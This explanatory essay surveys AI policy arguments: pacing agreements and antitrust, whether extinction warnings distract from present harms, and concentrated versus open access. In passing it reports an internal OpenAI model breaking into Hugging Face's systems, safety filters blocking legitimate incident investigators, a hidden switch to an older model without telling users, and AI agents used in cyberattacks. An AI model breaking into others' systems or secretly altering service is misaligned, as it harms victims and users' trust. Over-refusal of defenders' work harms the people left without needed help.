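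But the truce would fail unless everyone else slowed down too. Suppose open-weight models are four months behind and the leading companies halve their speed. If open-weight developers keep their old pace, they gain half a month every month and catch up after eight months. Customers could then get the same quality elsewhere for less. The truce would last longer if the followers depended on copying the leaders' models, or if governments held them back. Amodei wants tighter limits on chip exports to China, but he has argued for them on national security grounds for years, so his support for them is weak evidence that he wants a truce for profit.

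Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but propose a way for the companies to hold safety talks without one. Their position is easier to defend than a claim that the danger is invented, since rivals can share a method for testing models without agreeing when to release them.

### Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published on 15 October, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues that independent experts are just as worried as the companies, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

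The evidence for the first claim is strong. In a 2024 survey led by Grace, mostly of academics, more than half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Hinton left Google to warn people, and Bengio did not work for a major AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon, who probably gave up millions too, accused his employer of recklessness a few weeks before it planned to sell shares, which is particularly hard to explain as part of a corporate plot.

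This shows that the companies didn't invent the fear, but they could still be using it. In the same way, a bank that wants fewer competitors can point to real bank failures, and independent economists will confirm that banks fail. Experts who worry about extinction also don't necessarily want OpenAI and Google to be free to agree on a pace of AI development.

Alexander has good evidence for his second claim too. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei took part in a long discussion with Yudkowsky and others about how to prevent AI from destroying humanity. He wasn't working in technology at the time. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he hoped AI organisations could cooperate on safety instead of racing. Then a policy adviser he hired proposed a coalition of AI developers that would eventually work with an international body. In a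 February 2015 blog post, months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman called superhuman AI perhaps the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

Amodei therefore had the basic idea of pacing about nine years before Anthropic's share sale, so he can't have made it up to impress investors. But people's motives can change or become mixed. The adviser recalled that Brockman answered the coalition proposal by asking how OpenAI would raise more money and win. Both attitudes were present in the same small company, and we can't tell from one leader's early statements which attitude is behind what a company asks for today.

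The claim that a plot would be foolish is the weakest of the three. It has some support, because the companies' warnings have brought them a suspicious regulator, calls for stricter laws and a lawsuit that seeks triple damages. A company that only wanted higher profits could have found a safer plan. But companies do sometimes make foolish plans, and frightening people may hurt them less than Alexander thinks. Investors evidently didn't panic when Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay its next model. Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8% in early trading, though one morning's share price is not much evidence.

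Anthropic's behaviour in November is better evidence than its leaders' old statements. It delayed its next model by at least six weeks and stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better protection against misuse. It also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on more capable ones during the first 14 days. Amodei observed that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company could lose much of its lead in six weeks. Anthropic did this without an exemption, much as Sacks had demanded. But it calls the measures experiments and can end them at any time.

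### Believing Amodei and still not trusting Anthropic

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, accepts that Amodei means what he writes, but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that his fear "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. He also wants the government to require tests that Anthropic already runs, which would give his company an advantage over rivals starting from nothing.

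Karpf's best argument is about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but evaluators invited by a company lack the government backing that lets bank supervisors threaten heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who do similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply to join the company, and are unlikely to make enemies there first. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

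Anthropic has since given six people from METR access of this kind. The company can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. A few days after Anthropic announced the arrangement, METR published a review that found the company's latest risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An evaluator afraid of Anthropic would hardly have written that, so METR seems more independent than Karpf feared. His objection about power still stands, because METR can't make Anthropic change anything and Anthropic could withdraw the access.

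The obvious remedy is to require evaluators by law. Karpf is a little unfair to Amodei on this point, because Amodei's September essay already called on governments to require them at other frontier companies. In November, Amodei (2026) made them one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Karpf would still object to letting Anthropic shape the law. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could do much more with its existing powers to hold AI companies liable for harm.

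### Three questions about one warning

Suppose the largest maker of smoke alarms campaigns for a law that requires one in every home. House fires are dangerous, and the company's founder may sincerely care about preventing them, but the law could still require a type of sensor that only her company makes. Anyone judging the law would have to read its sensor requirements, because the founder's sincerity and the danger of house fires wouldn't be enough to show that the law was a good one.

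Critics and defenders of AI companies often answer one of these questions as if it settled the others. Alexander shows that many of the speakers are sincere, and gives some reason to think the danger is real, but he says little about whether an exemption from competition law would be safe. Doctorow shows that a slowdown could be profitable, but it could also be necessary. Andreessen allowed for mixed motives in his 2023 essay by comparing the AI debate to Prohibition, which sincere Baptists campaigned for and bootleggers got rich from.

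Whether the rules would entrench large companies is the easiest of these questions to check, because the companies have published proposals:

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Likely effect on competition |
|---|---|---|
| State transparency laws such as SB 53 | Mainly frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Small |
| Mandatory testing, with power to block a release | Models above a compute threshold | Depends on how fairly officials use the power |
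| Embedded evaluators | Companies at or near the frontier | Small for a company that can afford frontier training |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next | Companies with a much more capable frontier model | Slows the leader most |
| Capability thresholds that can block training | Companies at or near the frontier | Could keep newcomers out if officials favour known companies |
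| Exemption from competition law | Companies that join the agreement | Lets rivals compete less |

The cost of compliance is a weak objection to most of these rules. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would be far from the frontier, so it would be exempt. A newcomer that wanted to reach the frontier would soon have to pay more than $1 billion for a single training run, and a $10 million compliance bill would add about 1% to that.

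The waiting period could even reduce concentration. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead and finishes a model that is much better at AI research. It has to wait 90 days before using that model to build the next one, and by then its rival has a model just as good. If automated research would turn a short lead into a large one, as Davidson and colleagues fear, this rule would limit the advantage. It works only if the rival doesn't also have to wait, so legislators would need to compare each new model with the best existing one, not with the company's own previous model.

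Power to block a model is more worrying. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that government should be able to block the release of models that present unacceptable risks in four areas, including cybersecurity and biological weapons. It also asked for safeguards against political favouritism. By November, Amodei also wanted government to be able to stop a company from training a model. Parekh calls this close to "a license to train" and thinks it got too little attention. Officials with this power could protect the companies they already dealt with, or use it against them, as Anthropic learned when the Commerce Department cut off its foreign users. The rule would particularly affect open-weight developers, because nobody can recall a model that the public has downloaded.

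Some of Anthropic's other positions don't fit a simple story about regulatory capture. Large companies often prefer one weak national law that overrides stricter state laws. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with the new rules to shield companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. A company seeking protection would have good reason to ask for the opposite on both points.

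The industry's lobbying doesn't fit that story either. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which was stricter than SB 53 and applied to models costing more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic first asked for changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. If safety laws reliably protected large companies, three of the largest would have been campaigning against their own interests. Since then Brockman has helped fund a political group that favours light national rules, while Anthropic has given $20 million to one that favours stronger safeguards. Companies could still want to protect themselves with rules they had written, but they don't agree on what those rules should be.

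The exemption is different because it would help the companies even if it made the public no safer. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He probably meant this as reassurance, since no company wants to fall behind by being careful. But an agreement that preserves every company's advantage would also keep rivals from overtaking the leader. The details matter a great deal, and Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks that no one yet knows how pacing would work.

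Most competition lawyers seem to think the companies can manage without an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected opinions from experts of different political views. Most opposed an exemption, but many thought official guidance would help. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety as cover for standards that reduce competition. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, a company can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a proposed plan. A favourable answer wouldn't stop customers from suing, as the plaintiffs in *Buist* did.

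A law that ordered companies to slow down would remove most of that risk and let a legislature that voters can replace set the pace. Anthropic now asks for such a law, but OpenAI does not, at least in the essay that Altman and Brockman published on 30 November. They called for shared limits on how capable AI may become, but Parekh found no role for government in their plan and no means of enforcement. Without a law, the companies would have to agree on those limits themselves, and *Buist* says that kind of agreement is illegal.

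## Does talk of catastrophe distract from the power companies hold today?

Reading about the risk of extinction from AI doesn't seem to make people care less about the harms AI does now. The claim that it does is the best-tested part of the distraction argument, and it is probably wrong. Nobody has good evidence on whether warnings of catastrophe have drawn the attention of newspapers and legislatures away from the power of AI companies.

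Stories about extinction could take up time that reporters, officials and voters would otherwise spend on surveillance, military AI, working conditions and corporate control. They could also make the companies look indispensable, as if only they understood the danger. Both could happen even if no company lobbied for a rule, so the argument doesn't depend on what companies ask for, as the charge of regulatory capture does.

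### From one essay to a common complaint

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied to the Statement on AI Risk on the day it appeared with *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the website of the research group fast.ai. They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do anything people feared from a rogue AI, and much sooner. They thought the greatest risks of past technologies came from people who used them to gather wealth and power, and that the executives who had signed the statement were best placed to do the same with AI.

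They also argued that if the executives believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything to governments. If the executives thought the danger was far off, more urgent harms should come first. This argument leaves out dangers that are some years away but take years to prepare for. Amodei now fears a disaster within 6 to 12 months, so few people can accuse him of worrying about the distant future, but critics can still ask why he wants to slow down rather than stop.

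*The AGI Mythology*, a chapter of *Artificial Power*, a 2025 report by the research group AI Now Institute, adds that hope and fear help the industry in the same way. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that will solve everything can justify any harm or expense. For example, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has dismissed the climate damage from data centres on the grounds that people won't coordinate to solve climate change anyway. The chapter argues that warnings of extinction also make flawed systems look all-powerful, encourage an arms race with China, and reduce the policy debate to whether AI should speed up or slow down. That last point fairly describes much of the debate about pacing a year later.

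Müller and Spielkamp criticise the reasoning behind the warnings in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in September 2025. They object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. Suppose a trillion people will live in future if humanity survives. A programme that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million then saves a million lives on average. By this arithmetic, that programme is ten times better than one certain to save 100,000 people alive today, even though it will almost certainly save nobody.

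Müller and Spielkamp are right that nobody can measure a change of one in a million, so a calculation like this only looks precise. But a person can prioritize preventing extinction without counting future generations. A 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million deaths on average, and many AI researchers think the chance is higher.

That December, O'Sullivan described in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* how the warnings raise the companies' standing. Executives who say they may destroy humanity become "indispensable intermediaries" between the public and the danger, a role that requires enormous investment, little regulation and few decision-makers. He also described people he thinks the debate leaves out, such as warehouse workers whose handheld devices time their movements, and moderators who look at images of child abuse so that AI can learn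 to filter them.

The complaint became much more common in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation and the calls for pacing. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that even if the executives are sincere, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid the known harms of AI. She adds that it came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) interprets the executives' warnings as a claim that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

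*AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) mainly blames the press. Bode complains that the coverage hardly used words such as "corruption" and "deregulation", and that it hid the deadlier problem of American regulators no longer functioning. A follow-up, *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), accuses reporters of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness. That claim misdescribes the warnings, because a swarm of AI agents could take over computers without being aware of anything.

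Merchant adds that the extinction story was drawing attention away from the story of AI as an instrument of American power. Trump had described AI that way to the UN, but the media seemed more interested in whether he would discuss AI safety with China. Merchant also recalls that John McCarthy invented the term "artificial intelligence" to raise money for a 1956 summer study, so people have promoted the field with a good story from the beginning.

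Lennard's point about timing is weak. Opposition to data centres had been building for some time, so a warning in almost any month of 2026 would have looked suspicious. She also acknowledges that AI shares fell during the alarm, which makes the warnings look less like a sales pitch. But her main argument still holds, because even a sincere warning can distract from the power that companies have today.

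### Three claims inside one argument

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the distraction argument formally. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, lets companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI. A further premise is that these effects distract from present harms.

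They find little evidence that talk of catastrophe causes any of these effects. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. Executives had plenty of influence over policy before anyone discussed extinction. Uuk, one of the authors, had a stake in the answer as an employee of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

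Swoboda and colleagues treat distraction as a single outcome, but at least three claims need separate tests: that people who hear about extinction care less about present harms, that news coverage of extinction crowds out coverage of those harms, and that lawmakers act on extinction at the expense of addressing those harms. One can be true while the others are false. For example, voters could worry about both extinction and present harms while their legislature passes laws only about bioweapons.

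### Five headlines and 10,800 people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts the public. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, each with different participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

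Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about AI's immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the groups' reactions.

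Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. The p-values here are corrected for running many tests. Researchers usually take a result seriously if its p-value is below 0.05.

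| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
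| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. Six of the seven ratings for immediate harm also rose, though mostly by amounts that could be chance, whereas distraction would have lowered them. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely.

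The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. That result alone would be a reason to take the distraction claim seriously, but the third experiment, which Hoes and Gilardi ran partly to check the first two, found a small rise. Its effect and uncorrected p-value (0.45) imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely. The third experiment was also more precise, because it had more participants and each rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. No independent team appears to have repeated the work.

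The study has other limits. Participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, whereas critics are worried about years of coverage. Participants could also give every danger a high rating, while someone with time for only one campaign has to choose. The present dangers that worried them most were ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses, and a person could remain just as worried about biased software while thinking less about who owns it.

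The University of Zurich, where both authors work, quotes Hoes as concluding that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. That is about right. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes too far when it cites the experiments as proof that the whole claim about distraction is false. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, more accurately says that the results count against the idea that individuals are distracted, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

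In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action, while messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern. That gives campaigners their own reason to talk about present harms. If the paper is right, warnings of extinction may have been too weak to distract many people, at least before September 2026.

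### What the newspapers printed

If extinction had come to dominate the news by 2024, it should have made up a large share of newspaper coverage of AI's dangers. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The AI model GPT-4o identified 16,312 that reported negative effects of AI and sorted those effects into categories, and an article could fall into more than one.

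About half the articles (50.6%) reported harms to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9% reported legal problems and violations of rights. Existential risks appeared in only 7.2%, while discrimination alone appeared in 13% and the environment in 1.9%. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%).

These figures make it hard to argue that extinction dominated the news in those years. They don't show whether it reduced coverage of other issues, because that depends on how coverage changed over time. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month about AI, 30 of them about surveillance. After a wave of alarm, they print 300, with 90 about extinction and 60 about surveillance. Surveillance's share has fallen from 30% to 20%, but the number of articles about it has doubled. A critic could cite the drop in share, and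 a defender could cite the extra articles. To settle the question, we would also have to know how many articles about surveillance the newspapers would have printed without the alarm.

Allaham and colleagues created a category for risks to do with structure and power, but left it out of the results because GPT-4o was bad at recognising those risks. The study therefore has no figure for the subject that AI Now and O'Sullivan say the press neglects.

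*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that coverage focused more on risk after ChatGPT appeared, and that writers more often mentioned "AI risks" without saying which ones. This gives the critics some support, because it is hard to hold anyone responsible for a vague danger. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, October 2026) compared 12,924 articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East and found that the North American stories leaned towards caution, though a cautionary story could be about a hospital's faulty software rather than extinction.

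Attention to economic harm also varies by country. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found socioeconomic and environmental risks in 44.6% of South African articles, 37.3% of American ones and 28.9% of Indian ones. The American figure again suggests that such risks had not disappeared from the news, but the study was finished before the alarm of September 2026. Bode's complaint about that month would be easy to check by counting words in the coverage. It may well be right about those few weeks even if it is wrong about the years before.

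### What lawmakers did

Politicians noticed the warnings. *Big bang, low bar* lists the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament among the places where extinction came up in 2023. For the warnings to have been a distraction, they must also have led politicians to neglect something else.

O'Sullivan offers three examples. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights, labour and competition, but placed its strongest duties on developers of the largest models. Britain set up a taskforce, now part of AISI, to study mainly extreme risks. The EU's AI Act regulates present harms but also has a section on systemic risks from general-purpose models.

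Swoboda and colleagues cite the same executive order as evidence against distraction, because it dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. They and O'Sullivan both describe the order accurately, but he looks at which duties were strongest, while they look at which subjects it covered. O'Sullivan's test is the better measure of priorities, since a government can mention a problem without committing to act on it. But strong duties for the largest models also bind the largest companies, so they are unlikely to distract from those companies' power. Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, which ended its protections against both kinds of danger.

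The evidence is clearer for California in 2024, when the governor signed several bills about deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks. Since then, lawmakers have turned to catastrophic risks, with SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York. Those laws do little about concentrated power, but that doesn't necessarily mean talk of extinction displaced laws that would have done more. Companies also lobby against rules that limit their power, which could explain the gap on its own.

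Some lawmakers have adopted the critics' view. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords said that fears for humanity's existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers, including cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation. That list does not include corporate power, so lawmakers who stop talking about extinction will not necessarily turn their attention to the companies' power.

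Müller and Spielkamp point to money and staff. Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, had spent $336 million on AI safety research, and its fellowship scheme placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence that people worried about extinction gained access to power, but weaker evidence that others lost it. In November 2023, after months of warnings about extinction, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

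Nobody seems to have properly tested the claim about lawmakers, which is probably the most important of the three. A proper test would compare similar legislatures over time. If those that took up catastrophe bills went on to pass fewer laws on surveillance, labour or market power than those that didn't, the critics would have evidence for their claim.

### One cause, different remedies

Many people answer the distraction argument by saying that the two concerns share a cause: companies can sell a surveillance tool or train a dangerous model without asking the public. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, raises both concerns by objecting that AI companies are deploying extremely dangerous technology without people's consent. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why private companies should have so much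 power over the human future, whether or not AI leads to extinction.

These writers took the warnings as a reason to distrust the companies. Newport, who is sceptical of the warnings, did the same in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, calling for intervention against the AI companies because their employees seemed willing to risk a catastrophe they believed in. The reactions of a few commentators aren't evidence of how the public reacted, but they show that a warning of extinction can make a company look reckless instead of indispensable.

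Present harms could also make a later catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing AI can worsen other existential risks. Müller and Spielkamp describe one way this could happen, in which human rights violations weaken a democracy, which then fails to coordinate against a larger threat.

The concerns overlap most on military AI. O'Sullivan objects to automated weapons that armies already use, and Hadshar fears that a president could use such weapons to stage a coup. Both have reason to want strict rules about who commands them. Anthropic, whose leaders talk about catastrophe more than most, gave up government business over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, two of the subjects that such talk supposedly distracts from.

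But people who agree on the problem can still want opposite policies. Someone who thinks extinction is close might let rival companies agree to slow down, while someone who fears corporate power would see that agreement as a cartel. Amodei wants tighter limits on chip exports to China, while AI Now regards such controls as part of the arms race that strengthens the industry. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there is a smaller conflict over how to spend a limited budget. Removing biased and toxic text from training data could help with present harms yet do nothing about existential ones, so a developer who can't fund work on both has to choose between them.

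Müller and Spielkamp think the conflict goes deeper, because longtermism is "designed to override the other" view. If preventing extinction justifies almost any harm, a violation of workers' rights can never outweigh it. That is a serious problem for anyone who reasons this way, but a person can fear extinction and still refuse to sacrifice basic rights. Someone worried about extinction could easily support the institutions Lazar and colleagues wanted, which would reduce existing risks and also prepare for new ones.

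Some proposals could be changed to address both future catastrophe and the power companies hold today. Evaluators who work inside AI companies currently look mainly for dangerous capabilities and broken safety commitments. A law could also require them to report who has access to unreleased models, any secret instructions executives have added, and which police forces and armies are customers.

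## Is advanced AI safer in a few hands or in many?

The answer depends on the danger. If one person with a powerful model could start a pandemic before anyone could respond, the fewer people who have the model, the better. If whoever holds the best AI might use it to rule everyone else, it is safer to have several holders of roughly equal strength who can check each other. Limits on access make a pandemic less likely, but they give more power to those who keep it.

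Suppose a model can design a dangerous virus and plan an election campaign better than any human adviser. If its developer withholds it because of the virus risk, terrorists can't use it, but neither can the opposition party. The developer's executives can still use it to plan campaigns. The developer could instead sell the model with a filter that blocks questions about viruses, but its own staff would still have the unfiltered version, and outsiders might find a way around the filter.

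### The case for many hands

In July 2023 a group of researchers, many of them connected to OpenAI or Google, proposed that governments set safety standards for the development of frontier models and perhaps require a license for it. Jeremy Howard, a founder of fast.ai, replied in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that this could make a catastrophe more likely. He points out that a frontier model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, and that nobody can guarantee such a tool will never do harm. A developer who has to guarantee it can only keep the model to itself and sell a narrow, supervised service.

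The developer's staff would still have the full model. They could study it, retrain it for new tasks and use it to build a better one, so they would pull further ahead of everyone else. People who wanted money or power would try to steal the model, or to get jobs at the company or the licensing office. Howard thought the board deciding who could build frontier models might become the most powerful group in the world.

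Some of Howard's argument no longer holds. He expected that any large company could train its own model for about $100 million, and that gamers might pool their graphics cards to train open ones. Frontier models now cost far more than that, which has kept most companies from competing with the leaders even without a licensing law. But he was right that insiders would use their best models to build the next ones, as OpenAI and Anthropic now do.

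Howard wanted governments to regulate how people use AI instead of how companies develop it, because a model that nobody uses can't hurt anyone. In July 2026 an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The incident is consistent with Howard's principle, since OpenAI was using the model, but a law that covered only products and their customers would not have applied to that use.

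More recent advocates of wide access concede more about the risks. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, but he objects to a handful of companies deciding who may work at the frontier and on what. His example is how Anthropic restricted Fable 5, its public version of Mythos, in June 2026.

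*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), published by the Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank, explains how the restrictions worked. When a question touched on hacking or biology, an older model answered it and the user was notified. The older model also took over if the user seemed to be collecting answers to train another model, but the user was not told. Researchers protested, and Anthropic apologised and made that switch visible two days after the release. Konwinski objected that the company's leaders had assumed the decision was theirs to make.

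The hidden switch is a good example because it hindered people who might build competing models. A company that filters answers to prevent attacks can use the same filter to protect its business, and customers might not notice.

The Stimson commentary also argues that restrictions delay access only briefly. It cites an estimate that open models trail the frontier by six to nine months, and concludes that anyone could download a model as capable as Mythos within a year. It says governments should use that time to repair software and strengthen critical systems. But while officials were restricting Mythos, the Trump administration was proposing to cut $700 million from the 2027 budget of the agency that defends American infrastructure from cyberattacks. The commentary accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, so its main point is that governments should use the delay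 well.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist born under a dictatorship in Egypt, calls concentrated power the greatest risk from AI in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026). He thinks that competition between several closed companies is much safer than a monopoly, and that open-weight models make it safer still. In an essay that July, he put the burden of proof on anyone who wants a single, supremely powerful AI. He argued that tyranny has caused some of the worst disasters of the past century, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments.

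That standard would also weaken the warning about concentrated AI power, because nobody has staged a coup with robot soldiers either. Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. In Grace and colleagues' survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Much of Naam's disagreement with supporters of restriction is therefore about how likely AI is to cause such an outcome, and they could hate dictatorship as much as he does.

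### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" makes the best-known general argument for restriction. It compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. We have not drawn one yet, but we can't see a ball's colour before we draw it, and we can't put it back afterwards.

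Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, which is why few states have them. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery. Almost everyone would have chosen not to make one, but a few among billions of people would have destroyed cities. Banning glass, metal and batteries would have been impractical.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The world is currently vulnerable because police can't reliably stop small groups that plan in secret, no world authority can reliably stop states, and people's motives vary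 so much that somebody will always want to cause destruction.

If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true, a world with "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, needs extraordinarily effective policing, strong global government or both. Bostrom described one extreme version in which everyone wears a device that constantly watches them. He acknowledged that a tyrant could use such a system, and he did not claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true.

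Howard largely agrees with Bostrom about what control would require. He argues that because people can train models on ordinary graphics cards, a government could enforce limits on training only by monitoring everyone's computers. He takes this as a reason to reject the limits. Bostrom's argument implies that even surveillance on that scale could be worth accepting if the alternative were almost certain devastation. They disagree about whether AI is that dangerous, which Bostrom's urn metaphor cannot establish.

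AI might also help someone else draw a black ball. In a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, Amodei worried that a capable model could help people quickly turn pandemic viruses into weapons using widely available materials. Developing, making and distributing vaccines would take years even in the best case, whereas a software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day. Someone could therefore consistently support wide access to a model that finds software flaws and oppose it for one that designs viruses, though a general-purpose model may do both.

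### Attackers and defenders in 2026

Cyberattacks provide the best recent evidence, which gives some support to both sides. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models, or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers.

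*CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes the agency's description of AI agents that quickly tried one internet-facing system after another. Some organisations' services went down, and in other cases the attackers gained a foothold inside the network. But the agents exploited no new kinds of weakness and used only common tools.

This confirms that open-weight models help attackers, mostly by making familiar attacks faster and cheaper. It doesn't show how much a ban on open models would achieve, because the agency didn't separate the use of open models from the use of resold access. Attackers who lost open models could pay for resold access instead.

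AI was also helping defenders. Three weeks earlier, the head of the NCSC had said that people were using it to find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, adds that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The November report suggests that this had begun to change. A patch protects only those who install it, so better AI can help careful organisations while making careless ones easier to attack.

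The break-in at Hugging Face gave defenders their strongest argument for open weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. This required submitting many real attack commands, which the models' safety filters blocked because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually take days, without sending the stolen passwords in the records outside the company. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the reconstructed timeline had about 17,600 events.

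Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, concluded that defenders need tools close to the frontier within hours or even minutes (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). His company promotes open models, so he was likely to reach that conclusion, but the facts support it. The attacking model belonged to one of the few companies that would control advanced AI if access were restricted, and the victim could respond quickly only because another developer had published its model's weights.

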